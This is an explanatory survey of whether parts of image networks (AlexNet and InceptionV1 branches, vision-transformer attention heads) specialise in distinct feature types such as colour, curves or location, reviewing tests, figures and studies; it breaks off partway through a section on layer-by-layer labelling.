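# Branch specialisation in vision transformers: do layers split into parts that handle distinct feature types?

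## What a branch is and what it means for one to specialise

A branch is a part of a neural network that computes in parallel with other parts and cannot use their results until the network merges the outputs. Branch specialisation occurs when features of one type gather in one branch instead of spreading evenly across the branches. A feature is a property of the image that the network represents, such as an edge, curve, colour or texture. Researchers first saw this pattern in convolutional networks, an older family of image-recognition systems that slide small filters over a picture. The first layers of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, were split into two halves, and one half developed mostly colour detectors while the other developed mostly black-and-white edge detectors. *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Olah and colleagues, 2021) named the pattern and reported it in later layers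 and in other networks.

Many image systems now use a different design, the vision transformer (ViT). It too has units that run side by side, known as attention heads, and the question is whether these heads, or any other parts of a ViT, divide the features among themselves in the same way. Some heads lean clearly towards one kind of feature, but the published evidence does not show a clean split. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) studied CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. They found heads whose output mostly tracks colour, shape or location, and other heads with no role they could name. In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) looked at six vision transformers and reported that a single part can carry several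 features and that some features need several parts.

### How a vision transformer processes an image

The design comes from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), which applied the transformer, by then standard in language processing, to images with as few changes as possible. Its smallest model, ViT-Base or ViT-B, is a convenient example, with 12 layers and 86 million parameters.

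The model cuts each image into square patches of 16 by 16 pixels. At the training resolution of 224 by 224 pixels, this gives a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. A learned linear map turns the pixel values of each patch into a vector of 768 numbers, called a token. The model then adds a position embedding to each token, a learned vector for that patch's place in the grid, because attention has no other information about where the patch was. It also puts a class token in front, which starts out the same for every image and whose final state represents the whole image. This brings the total to 197 tokens.

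Each layer then does two things in turn. First, its attention sublayer moves information between tokens through 12 heads. For each token, a head computes three vectors of 64 numbers: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of one token's query with every token's key, divides by the square root of 64, and converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to one. The head's result for that token is the weighted average of all the values, which an output matrix maps from 64 numbers back to 768. The queries and keys therefore determine which tokens the head reads from, while the values and the output matrix determine what it copies. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stress that these two operations are separable. A head might therefore specialise in which tokens it reads from or in what it copies, and evidence for one kind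 of specialisation is not evidence for the other.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block follows the attention layer and transforms each token separately. In ViT-B, it expands each token's 768 numbers to 3,072 neurons, applies a non-linear function and maps the result back to 768.

Both steps add their output to the token instead of overwriting it, so at any point in the network the token is a running sum of everything that earlier parts have added to it. Elhage and colleagues, writing about small language models, call this sum the residual stream. In the usual terms, heads and MLP blocks "read from" and "write to" the stream, which does no processing itself.

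### The final representation as a sum of contributions

Because every part only adds, one can write the final class token as a plain sum:

z = z(0) + Σ a(l, h) + Σ m(l)

Here z is the class token after the last layer, z(0) is its starting value, a(l, h) is the vector that head h in layer l added to it, and m(l) is the vector that the MLP block of layer l added. For ViT-B the sum has 1 + 144 + 12 = 157 terms, each 768 numbers long. Each term is the direct contribution of one part. Gandelsman and colleagues also split each head's term into one vector per token, multiplied by that token's attention weight. That gives 144 × 197 = 28,368 vectors for the heads alone, and lets them see what each patch contributed through each head.

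The 12 heads of an attention layer fit the definition of a branch because they all start from the same input, none has access to the results of the others, and their outputs are combined only by addition. The standard description obscures this. In it, the model joins the heads' 12 results of 64 numbers each into one vector of 768 and multiplies it by one large matrix, which looks as if it mixed the heads together. Elhage and colleagues point out that this matrix can be cut into 12 blocks, one for each head, and that the product then equals the sum of 12 separate products.

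Balasubramanian and colleagues applied the decomposition beyond the plain ViT, to designs such as Swin and MaxViT, which compute attention within windows or grids. They automated it by tracing a model's computation backwards until they reached a non-linear step. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) still starts its analysis of CLIP from the same sum.

Most models normalise the final token before using it, which rescales it by an amount that depends on the spread of its values. Gandelsman and colleagues show that, for a given image, one can apply this rescaling to each term of the sum separately. But the scale is calculated from the whole sum, so the size of one head's share depends a little on all the others.

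More importantly, the sum records only direct contributions. A colour detector in layer 3 could matter a great deal because heads in layer 9 use its output, yet contribute little to the final sum directly. Gandelsman and colleagues illustrate this with mean ablation, which replaces a part's output with its average over many images to see what the model loses. When they did this to the direct contributions of all MLP blocks in a ViT-B version of CLIP, accuracy on ImageNet, the standard set of labelled photographs, fell only from 70.22% to 67.04%. Later heads still received the blocks' original output, so the small drop does not show that the MLP blocks are dispensable.

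### Where a head differs from a true branch

The ViT architecture keeps each head separate from the others in its layer for only one attention step, whereas the two halves of AlexNet stayed separate for two whole layers. The model then adds the outputs of all 12 heads together in the residual stream. The MLP block takes that sum as input, and every head in the next layer can use the output of any earlier head.

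Voss and colleagues tentatively suggested that branches specialise because of a feedback loop during training. Training pushes the early half of a branch to form features that the late half can use, and pushes the late half to form features that can be built from those in the early half. This loop requires a branch with an early and a late half, and a single attention head has little room for it because, apart from the attention weights, a head consists of linear maps. If the same pressure exists in a ViT, it probably has to work across layers.

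Trained weights could in principle create a partition that the architecture does not impose. Elhage and colleagues explain that a head writes into a small subspace of the residual stream, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can easily write into subspaces that do not overlap. A later head can then read mainly from one of these subspaces. Elhage and colleagues multiply the output weights of the earlier component by the input weights of the later one to get "virtual weights", which measure how strongly the two connect. If some heads in layer 3 had strong virtual weights to some heads in layer 7 and weak ones to everything else, and both groups processed colour, the model would effectively have a colour branch.

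There is little room for this, though. A stream 768 numbers wide can hold only 12 non-overlapping subspaces of 64 dimensions, but ViT-B has 144 heads and 36,864 MLP neurons writing into it. They must share some of that space unless later parts clear out what earlier ones wrote, and Elhage and colleagues saw only hints of such clearing. Voss and colleagues expected residual streams to be "unusually polysemantic". A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated features, which causes much of the difficulty in what follows.

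### Which parts could specialise

Attention heads are the obvious candidates for branches, because they are separate by design and all heads in a layer are the same size. Most of the research is about them.

Whole residual blocks can also be treated as branches. If every block adds to a common sum, a deep network can be redrawn, at least to some extent, as a set of parallel blocks. Voss and colleagues did this for residual convolutional networks. They typically saw blocks specialise in very deep networks such as ResNet-152, and guessed that a block's exact position matters little at that depth. A 12-layer ViT is much shallower, so the guess may not apply to it.

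Groups of neurons within an MLP block could also specialise, but the architecture does not divide the neurons into groups. All 3,072 neurons read the same token and write to the same residual stream. To claim that 200 of them form a colour group, a researcher first has to identify the group, and may mistake noise for one.

Routed experts occur only in mixture-of-experts models, a variant of the design that replaces an MLP block with several parallel ones. A router, which is a small learned function, sends each token to one or a few of these experts. The experts have clear boundaries within their layer, but the router sorts whole tokens, so each expert receives all the features of the patches sent to it. If experts specialise, they may therefore do so by image content more than by feature type.

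A head can also specialise in a region of the image rather than a type of feature, for example by always covering the upper left corner. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) distinguishes heads that focus on different regions, which appeared after a change in training, from heads that respond to different semantic content within an image, which it reports for the widely used model DINOv2.

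Branch specialisation is a difference between parts of a network at the same depth. It is distinct from specialisation by depth, where early layers might represent edges and late layers objects without any branch specialising. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured both kinds of difference. For every head in a larger model with 16 heads per layer, they computed the average distance in the image over which the head gathers information. This distance grew with depth, but heads also differed within the lowest layers, where some already covered most of the image while others stayed consistently local.

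In *DeAR*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose that functional specialisation in models like CLIP lies between individual heads and not between layers. They examined only layers 9 to 12 of a 12-layer model, so they cannot rule out differences between those layers and the first eight. Their results do support specialisation between heads, because their examples of an object head, a shape head, a colour head and a location head are all in layer 12, and depth therefore cannot explain how these heads differ.

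### Four tests for specialisation

Researchers use "specialised" for several different findings. Splitting these into four tests helps, because a part can pass one and fail another.

*Concentration* means that most features of one type sit in one part. Voss and colleagues found a clear example in one layer of InceptionV1, a convolutional network with four-way branches. All nine detectors that distinguish colour from black and white were in a branch with 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. Random placement would put about one of the nine there, and they estimated the chance of all nine landing there at less than one in a hundred million.

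Counting works when each feature corresponds to one neuron. When a feature is a pattern over many neurons, we have to measure what share of it lies in each branch. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) extracts such patterns with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activity using only a few patterns at a time. It then measures how much of a pattern's norm (its length as a vector) falls on the neurons of one branch, and classes a feature with about 40% in one branch as specialised there. Whether 40% is a lot depends on the size of the branch, so it should be compared with the share the branch would have if the pattern were spread evenly over the layer's neurons.

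*Selectivity* is the extent to which a part handles one feature type and little else. Ma and colleagues measure it with Concept Entropy. They describe each head with a list of phrases, assign each phrase to the nearest attribute in a set, such as colour, shape or texture, and compute the entropy −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the fraction of phrases under each attribute. A head whose phrases all concern colour scores 0, while one whose phrases spread evenly over five attributes would score about 2.3 bits. The score depends on the list of attributes, because the method assigns every phrase to one of them, even a phrase that fits none.

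Polysemantic units fail this test, and they are common. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) lists a head whose best text descriptions are "musicians", "motorcycles" and "archery". Splitting the model into pairs of one neuron and one head generally made the units less polysemantic, but some polysemanticity remained. *VisionLogic* (2025) reports that, in both a convolutional network and a ViT, one learned unit can cover different visual concepts and several units can cover the same one.

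Balasubramanian and colleagues scored every part of a model against every feature, by how closely the part's contribution follows the full representation along the feature's directions. In models trained on ImageNet, many parts encoded the same feature, which is a failure of concentration. In the larger Swin and MaxViT, individual parts did not respond strongly to any feature, but combinations of parts encoded features well. They concluded that a continuous score describes such models better than a label on each part. They defined each feature type by a list of words, which they say they chose arbitrarily ("location", for instance, was sea, beach, forest, desert, city, sky and marsh), and other lists could change the scores.

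A test of *necessity* removes the part and measures what changes. If a head handles location, removing it should affect the model's use of location more than its use of other features. Gandelsman and colleagues tried this on photographs of birds with misleading backgrounds. Removing the location heads from a large CLIP model raised accuracy on the worst-affected group from 47.7% to 72.9%, while the best of five trials that each removed ten random heads reached 57.7%. The random trials are an essential comparison because they show that removing arbitrary heads can raise accuracy by 10 points. *Head Pursuit* (2025), which studies the language half of a vision-language model, uses a tighter control by matching the number of random heads in each layer to the number of targeted heads.

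A change in performance after a removal is weak evidence of specialisation by itself. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) reports removing the 144 heads of a ViT-B version of CLIP one at a time, and some removals improved image retrieval, by up to 1.2% in mean recall. Even a loss on one task but not another can mislead, because the first task may be easier to disrupt. A double dissociation, a term from the study of brain injuries, is stronger evidence. In one, removing part A harms task 1 but not task 2, and removing part B does the reverse, so one task being easier to disrupt cannot explain both results. The bird experiment provides at most half of a double dissociation, because it removed location heads and looked at reliance on location.

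*Recurrence* means that the same split returns when one retrains the model or trains a different one. Voss and colleagues report that the AlexNet split returns on retraining, in other architectures with divided first layers, and on another set of natural images. In a ViT, one can swap two heads within a layer, along with their weights, without changing the sum of the heads' outputs, so head 5 in one training run has no reason to match head 5 in the next. The set of roles in a layer can still recur, but to test for this one has to match heads by what they do.

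Consistency across images is easier to show than consistency across training runs. *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that some heads favour foreground objects and others the background across many kinds of scene. This shows that the roles are stable, but not that a new training run would produce them. The closest evidence that feature types recur across ViTs comes from Gandelsman and colleagues, who studied a large CLIP model, and Ma and colleagues, who studied a smaller one. Both list heads for colour, shape, texture, objects and location, but they used the same labelling method, and neither trained a model from a new random start.

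## Built-in branches and weight structure in convolutional networks

### AlexNet's two halves

In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) split AlexNet into two branches because the whole network was too large for the 3 GB of memory on one of their graphics cards. They put half of the filters on each of two cards and let the cards exchange results only at certain layers. The first layer has 96 filters, 48 on each card, and each filter covers 11 by 11 pixels in three colours. Filters in the second layer take input only from first-layer filters on their own card. Filters in the third layer take input from both cards, and those in the fourth and fifth layers again take input only from their own card.

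Krizhevsky and colleagues found that colour-specific filters formed mostly on one of the two GPUs used to train their network. This happened in every run, whatever the random starting weights, although the GPUs could swap roles. They attributed the split to the restricted connections between the GPUs but did not investigate further. They did not report the number of runs or how many filters broke the pattern.

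The first layer is easy to inspect because its filters act directly on red, green and blue values, so one can display each filter as a small picture. Deeper layers need feature visualisation, which uses optimisation to compute an image that most strongly excites a chosen neuron. With this method, Voss and colleagues followed the split into AlexNet's second layer. The split was much less clear in later layers, where they saw dozens of small clusters of neurons, each within one branch, but warned that such clusters are hard to tell from noise. The split is therefore clear in only two of the five convolutional layers of AlexNet, the network that gave rise to the idea.

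### Counting features in InceptionV1

InceptionV1 allowed a better test at greater depth. Each of its nine blocks has four branches, which differ in filter size and number of neurons. Voss and colleagues focused on the 5×5 branch, which makes up a small part of each layer. They found that specialisation is clearest in small branches, because these can be devoted to a narrow range of features.

The nine colour detectors described earlier are all in this branch, in a layer called mixed3a. In the next layer, mixed3b, the 5×5 branch has 96 of the 480 neurons but all 30 of the curve-related features, including curves, circles, spirals and S-shapes. It also has a disproportionate number of boundary, eye and fur detectors. In the following layer, mixed4a, the same branch appeared to hold complex shapes and three-dimensional geometry, but Voss and colleagues could not count these features because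 they had no full list for that layer.

The chance calculation for mixed3a is short. Suppose someone places the nine colour detectors at random among 256 positions, 32 of which belong to the 5×5 branch. The first lands in the branch with probability 32/256. If it does, 31 of the remaining 255 positions are in the branch, and so on:

P = (32/256) × (31/255) × … × (24/248) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁹

That is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, below the published bound of 10⁻⁸. The same calculation for the 30 curve features gives roughly 2 × 10⁻²³, below the published bound of 10⁻²⁰.

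These figures rule out random placement if the categories are sound. But people from the same research group had looked at the neurons before naming the categories, and they noticed the pattern while browsing layers with a viewing tool. Searching many categories and branches makes a striking coincidence more likely, but a thousand comparisons, each as unlikely as the one in mixed3a, would still produce such a result by luck only about 2.5 times in a million.

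A more serious worry is how the observers drew category boundaries. Neurons in one branch share a filter size and may look alike for that reason, so an observer could put similar detectors from other branches in a different category. If mixed3a really had twelve colour detectors and the observers had misclassified three outside the branch, the chance of finding at least nine of the twelve inside it would still be only about 4 in ten million, so errors of that size would weaken the result but not overturn it. Blind labelling would resolve this, and for colour one could avoid human labels by comparing each neuron's response to the same photographs in colour and in greyscale.

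### Filter size as a rival explanation

Even a sound count does not show that the branching caused the grouping. The specialised branches in InceptionV1 have larger filters than their neighbours, which use 3×3 or 1×1 filters. A curve extends over several positions, so a 5×5 filter may be better at detecting one. Curve detectors would then be concentrated wherever the large filters are, largely regardless of the separate wiring.

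Voss and colleagues raise this problem and address it by comparing mixed3a and mixed3b, adjacent layers that contain fairly similar features and work at the same scale. If filter size alone decided where features go, the 5×5 branch should hold the same types in both layers. But they saw no curves in the 5×5 branch of mixed3a and no colour features in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b.

The reply shows that filter size does not fully determine what a branch specialises in, but filter size could still matter in combination with depth. Curve detectors in mixed3b are more elaborate than those in mixed3a and might need the larger filter more. AlexNet provides better evidence against the filter-size explanation, because each of its two cards holds 48 first-layer filters of 11 by 11 pixels. Only the wiring separates the two halves, and they still specialise.

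### The proposed feedback loop

The feedback loop that Voss and colleagues propose would amplify small initial differences between branches. Suppose, for example, that random starting weights give one branch of a two-branch network slightly more colour filters in its first layer. That branch's second-layer neurons then learn to use colour more easily than fine edges, and the corrections that training sends back through them improve the colour filters in turn.

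They also suggest that if one has to cut a network into pieces that can exchange little information, it makes sense to keep similar features in the same piece, because they probably need to communicate more.

They offer the loop as an intuition, and no experiment in the article isolates it. The feedback would amplify any initial difference, such as horizontal edges in one branch and vertical edges in the other, so it cannot by itself explain why AlexNet divides along colour every time. Something must also favour colour before the loop begins.

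### A colour axis in networks without branches

Voss and colleagues suggested that branch specialisation follows a pattern of connections that a network would learn anyway. Networks with and without branches form many of the same features, including colour detectors and edge filters in the first layer, so they reasoned that the connections between these features are probably similar too. An ordinary network might already contain a colour part and a black-and-white part with weak links between them, and in a branched network each part would settle into its own branch.

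To look for such parts, they took the weights between the first two convolutional layers of networks in which those layers have no branches. They replaced each weight with its absolute value, because the question was which neurons connect to which, regardless of whether a connection excites or inhibits. They then applied a singular value decomposition, which writes the table of weights as a sum of simple patterns in order of size:

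|W| = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u contains a score for every first-layer neuron, each v contains a score for every second-layer neuron, and σ is the size of the pattern. Neurons with similar scores tend to connect to the same neurons in the other layer.

In InceptionV1, the largest pattern separated colour neurons from black-and-white ones. The next largest seemed to follow spatial frequency, which is how fine or coarse a neuron's preferred stimulus is. Voss and colleagues show similar plots for a version trained on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs, but they label the axes "color?" and "frequency?".

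The largest pattern in a table of weights does not necessarily separate two kinds of neuron. Suppose two colour neurons and two black-and-white neurons each connect with strength 3 to their own kind in the next layer and with strength 1 to the other kind. The largest pattern has size 8 and gives all four neurons the same score, because it reflects only that each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. The pattern that separates the two kinds comes second, with size 4. In any table without negative entries, the largest pattern can have scores of a single sign, so it mostly reflects overall connection strength. Subtracting the average first removes this effect and, in this example, makes the separating pattern the largest. Principal component analysis normally includes this step, and the article's credits call the experiment "weight PCA". If the researchers used the raw table, though,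 their colour axis could partly mean that colour neurons have stronger or weaker connections overall.

The decomposition also lacks a baseline. Every table of weights has a largest pattern, and the article does not report how much of the total this one accounts for or how it compares with the largest pattern in shuffled weights.

However, it did lead to the prediction that a first layer with more than two branches should divide by both colour and frequency, if colour is the main division and frequency the next. Voss and colleagues trained a small network on ImageNet, with four branches in the first layer and a design close to InceptionV1 after that. One branch specialised in high-frequency, black-and-white features, another in mid-frequency, mostly black-and-white features, a third in mid-frequency colour features, and the last in low-frequency colour features.

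This result agrees with the prediction, but it comes from one network and was judged by eye. Frequency and colour were also correlated, with the finest patterns in black and white and the coarsest in colour. AlexNet has the same correlation, as its colour detectors are low-frequency. Four branches varying along a single scale, from fine and grey to coarse and coloured, would look much the same, so the result does not establish two independent divisions.

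### Later layers of InceptionV1

Counting single neurons becomes unreliable in the later layers, where many neurons are polysemantic. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the first five layers of InceptionV1 to separate the features mixed within such neurons. Matthew Bozoukov extended the method to the five layers from mixed4a to mixed4e in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*.

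In the formula for his autoencoders, x is a layer's activity at one position in the image and z is a much longer list, with one entry for the strength of each pattern:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc), x′ = W_dec z + b_dec

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and offsets b to bring the reconstruction x′ close to x. Bozoukov set k to 32, made z sixteen times as long as x, and trained each autoencoder on about a billion activity vectors. He trained one per layer rather than one per branch because Gorton had found that many features are spread over neurons in more than one branch. Such features limit how specialised the branches are.

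Bozoukov agrees with the earlier impression that the 5×5 branch of mixed4a has features for complex geometric shapes. In mixed4b, the same branch favours animals in particular positions or poses, such as facing left or standing on the right of the image. In mixed4c, it has a mixture of pose features and general animal features, and in mixed4d and mixed4e it has features for particular dog breeds. The 1×1 branch of mixed4d favours colour.

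He also traced a path through three layers. Features for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b feed a feature for animal faces in mixed4c, which feeds features for fluffy white fur and dog legs in mixed4d. All of them lie largely in the 5×5 branches, even though the network joins its branches at the end of every block, so a 5×5 branch can take input from any branch of the previous block.

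The measurements behind this are less convincing than the examples. The earlier figure of 40% is for the animal-face feature, and the animal-part features in mixed4d have between 40% and 60% of their norm in the 5×5 branch. The 5×5 branch of mixed4c has 64 of 512 neurons, or one in eight. Bozoukov does not say how he calculated the share of the norm. If he used the share of the squared length, an evenly spread feature would have 12.5% in the branch, and 40% would be more than three times that. If he divided the length of the branch's part by the length of the whole, an evenly spread feature would have √(1/8), or about 35%, and 40% would be barely higher.

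The sampling may also favour animals. He kept only the ten strongest activity vectors from each image, which leaves out most of the background, and a large part of ImageNet is dogs. Animal features should then be common in every branch, so what matters is how much more common they are in the 5×5 branch than elsewhere. He gives only examples, not a full inventory, so a count like the one for mixed3a isn't possible.

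Bozoukov's results also complicate two earlier arguments. Voss and colleagues answered the filter-size objection by noting that 5×5 branches in adjacent layers held different features. Bozoukov concludes that branches with the same filter size hold similar features from layer to layer, as one would expect if filter size strongly influenced which features each branch learned. The other argument relies on a feedback loop acting on the early and late halves of a branch, but the 1×1 branch is a single convolution and has no such halves. If it does specialise in colour, a simpler reason may be that colour, unlike a pose, can be detected from a single position.

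### Modularity in networks without branches

Another line of work asks whether ordinary networks divide into parts at all, without asking beforehand what the parts do. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treat a network as a graph. Each neuron is a point (in a convolutional network, each channel), and the absolute weight between two neurons is the strength of the link between them. An algorithm called spectral clustering sorts the neurons into 12 groups so that strong links fall inside groups as far as possible. The normalised cut, or n-cut, scores the outcome:

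n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the links that leave group i, and vol(Xᵢ) is the total strength of all links attached to its neurons. Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives the average share of a group's connection strength that leaves the group, so a low value means the groups are well separated.

Any network with uneven weights can be grouped to some extent, so Filan and colleagues also shuffled the weights within each layer and scored the shuffled networks for comparison. The table shows their results for six networks trained on ImageNet, with each n-cut converted to the average share of a group's connection weight that goes to other groups.

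| Network | Trained weights | Shuffled weights (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| VGG-19 | 61.1% | 63.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 65.8% | 70.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 52.7% | 53.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Inception-V3 | 24.2% | 24.5% |

All six networks score better than at least 98 of their 100 shuffles, so the structure is real but slight. In VGG-16, about two thirds of the connection strength runs between groups even after training. Inception-V3 scores low mainly because its design already has branches, and training adds almost nothing. Groups can also follow depth, with early layers in one and late layers in another, which would not count as branch specialisation.

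Results for smaller networks depended on the training method. Fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits were reliably more separable than their shuffles unless the researchers penalised large weights, but most small convolutional networks were not. A VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, was reliably more separable than its shuffles only when the researchers combined dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, with pruning, which deletes weak connections. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), the earlier version of the work, which the Distill article cites for support, similarly found that only one of ten CIFAR-10 networks was more separable than all 320 of its shuffles, and that five were less separable than all of theirs.

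Filan and colleagues also tested what produces separation. They placed two digits side by side in one image and asked for the last digit of their sum, which a network can compute by processing each half separately before combining them. Relative to their shuffled versions, fully connected networks trained on this task were more separated than networks trained on pairs of the same digit. This fits the idea that parts form when computations are independent. Another experiment mixed digits with pictures of vertical lines. If different parts handled different kinds of image, the mixture should have given lower n-cuts than either set alone. The scores fell in between, although the researchers doubted that a set as artificial as the lines would generalise.

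A group of strongly linked neurons need not share a function. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether such groups do by splitting each group by layer and comparing each part with 19 random sets of neurons of the same size from the same layer, which controls for depth. They measured how much accuracy fell when they deleted each group, and they computed an image that excites the whole group. If one image can strongly excite all the neurons, they probably respond to related features.

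In VGG-16, deleting a weight-based group did roughly 40% to 50% more damage than deleting a random set, and the best image excited the group about 10% to 15% more. In ResNet-18, the typical group was slightly less important than a random set, although an unusual number of individual groups were very important. The groups did not specialise in classes. In VGG-16, deleting a group spread the damage more evenly over the classes than deleting a random set did. So the neurons in a group tend to share input features rather than a category of object, which is the kind of grouping that branch specialisation requires. But the method does not identify the shared feature, and an effect of 10% or 15% is far weaker than the all-or-nothing pattern in mixed3a.

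*Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) identifies modules by subtask instead of by clustering. It freezes a trained network and learns a mask that keeps or removes each weight, with a penalty that removes every weight the chosen subtask does not need. The remaining weights perform the subtask. Inverting the mask deletes these weights and keeps the rest. If the deleted weights serve only that subtask, the inverted network should fail at it and still perform the complementary one. This test is stricter than clustering because it requires exclusive use, and it can find a module even when its weights connect neurons that other modules also use.

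### Applying these tests to a vision transformer

Measuring how a feature is distributed over branches also works well for attention heads. The test is cleaner in one respect, because all heads in a layer have the same dimensions, whereas some branches in InceptionV1 have larger filters by design. In ViT-B, one can train a sparse autoencoder on the concatenated outputs of a layer's 12 heads and measure each feature's share in each head. An evenly spread feature would have one twelfth of its squared length in each head, or about 29% of its length, so a study has to state which measure it uses.

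Inspecting the first layer carries over less well to vision transformers. The filters that map pixels to tokens can be displayed as images, like AlexNet's, but every attention head takes the full token as input. The layer may therefore contain both colour filters and edge filters without either type belonging to a branch.

The weight decomposition needs more adaptation because it relies on individual weights having a fixed meaning. Weights between convolutional neurons have one because each neuron applies its own non-linear step. The 64 values inside an attention head have no such step, so one can rotate them and undo the rotation in the output matrix, which changes the absolute values of the weights but not what the head does. A usable version would take the virtual weights between an earlier head and a later one and reduce them to their size, the square root of the sum of their squares,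 which does not depend on the rotation. ViT-B has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, each with separate sizes for queries, keys and values. One could put these sizes in tables, decompose or cluster the tables, and compare them with shuffled versions, as Filan and colleagues did.

A strong link in such a table would show only that the later head can read what the earlier one writes. How much gets through for a given image depends on normalisation and the attention weights. The groups would also be unlabelled. Voss and colleagues could recognise a colour axis because colour is visible in first-layer filters, but a group of heads in layers 5 to 8 would need labels from another method. MLP neurons are easier to analyse through their weights, since each neuron has its own non-linear step and the absolute values of the weights between neurons are meaningful. However, the direct weights from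 one MLP block to the next leave out everything that passes through attention.

Learned masks work on any trained weights without such adaptation, but they require suitable subtasks. For example, researchers could train one mask for naming an object's colour and another for naming its shape, then check whether the masks keep different heads.

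## Feature types by depth in vision transformers

Weight clustering and learned masks are used to find groups of units that work in parallel. A vision transformer (ViT) could also sort its features by depth, with colours and edges in the early layers and objects in the late ones, without any division of labour within a layer. Researchers have found this kind of progression in many ViTs. But depth can't separate colour detectors from edge detectors, the two types that AlexNet kept apart, because both appear in the early layers of a ViT.

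### Filters in the patch embedding

Colour and edge patterns first appear in the patch embedding, the linear map that turns pixels into tokens. In ViT-B it has 768 filters, each covering a patch of 16 × 16 pixels in three colours, or 768 values. *Vision Transformer Visualization* (2022) points out that each filter's output depends on a single patch, so at this stage a token contains only local information. A token has as many numbers as a patch has values, so the embedding could in principle pass on everything in the patch without sorting it by feature type.

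Dosovitskiy and colleagues showed the top principal components of these filters, the patterns that account for most of the variation among them. The components looked like plausible building blocks for the fine structure within a patch. In *Quick ViTs*, Nordström et al. (2025) showed the first 16 components for their own models and mentioned that the filters of DINOv2 and DeiT III, two ViTs trained differently, look qualitatively different.

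Principal components can't show whether the filters form groups, though, because each component blends all the filters. A set of separate colour and edge filters can have the same components as a set in which every filter mixes colour and edges.

*Patches Are All You Need?* (2022) shows individual filters from ConvMixer, a convolutional network that, like a ViT, starts by cutting the image into patches. Some filters are stripes that respond to edges, others are blobs of colour, and a few look like noise. The paper includes a warning against reading much into them. Even if a ViT's filters look like these, pictures of them would not show that they form groups, since every head in the first layer takes the whole token as input.

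### Visualising MLP neurons

Researchers can study units beyond the embedding with feature visualisation, which Voss and colleagues used to study AlexNet beyond its first layer. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) adapted the method to ViTs in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* They start from random noise, calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the chosen neuron, and adjust the image to increase the neuron's activation. After 400 such steps, the image shows a pattern that strongly activates the neuron.

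Without constraints, this procedure tends to produce fine-grained noise that excites the neuron but resembles nothing. Ghiasi and colleagues therefore alter the image at random at every step by shifting it up to 32 pixels, changing its colours and adding noise, so that only robust patterns score well. They also penalise total variation, which is the amount of difference between neighbouring pixels. The image they look for is

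x* = arg max [ Σₖ Σₚ fₚ(aₖ(x)) − λ TV(x) ]

Here fₚ is the neuron's activity at patch p, aₖ is one of eight random alterations, TV is the total variation, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Each optimised image is checked against the photographs that most excite the same neuron. For one neuron in layer 5 of ViT-B, the optimised image looks like gravel. The photograph that most excites this neuron shows a lizard on a pebbly road, and the neuron is active over the gravel but not over the lizard.

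With this method, Ghiasi and colleagues found that MLP neurons in early layers respond to edges and textures, while those in deeper layers respond to parts of objects and then to whole objects. A neuron in layer 6 responds to grass together with snow, and one in the last layer to shopping carts. They applied the method to 38 models, including several versions of Swin. In CLIP, some late neurons respond to a theme rather than an object. One in layer 10 responds to skulls, tombstones, zombies and bloody weapons, and another to boomboxes, record players and other things related to music.

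These examples were chosen for display and come without a count of the neurons of each type in each layer. They support a general progression but do not show whether, say, a quarter of the neurons in layer 6 still respond to colour.

### Why attention units look like noise

The same procedure failed on the keys, queries and values of the attention layers. The optimised images were mostly high-frequency patterns and looked no different in deep layers than in early ones. Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that the model packs too many features into these vectors, which have 768 entries per token, compared with 3,072 neurons in the MLP block. In an appendix, they add that the visualisations are roughly meaningful in early layers, where there are fewer features.

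The number of entries is probably only part of the explanation. As with the other values inside a head, rotating the keys and queries together does not change what the head does, so a single key entry is an arbitrary component of whatever the head compares. A head could read only from blue patches even if each of its 64 key entries looked like noise when visualised alone.

The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether heads specialise, but it shows that neurons and heads need different methods. Researchers can study a single MLP neuron through the inputs that activate it, but they have to study a head as a whole, through the tokens it attends to and the vectors it outputs. Findings about one also don't carry over to the other. Each MLP neuron receives the summed output of all the heads before it, so a layer could have sharply specialised neurons and unspecialised heads, or the reverse.

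### Counting labels layer by layer

*From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) quantified the progression in four 12-layer ViTs of the same size but with different training. These were CLIP, DINOv2, a masked autoencoder (which learns by filling in hidden parts of images) and a model trained on labelled images. The study used an automatic method, CLIP-Dissect, to record each unit's responses to 113,305 images and label the unit with whichever of 20,000 common English words best matched the images that activated it most. The units were the 768 outputs of each MLP block, not the 3,072 neurons inside it.

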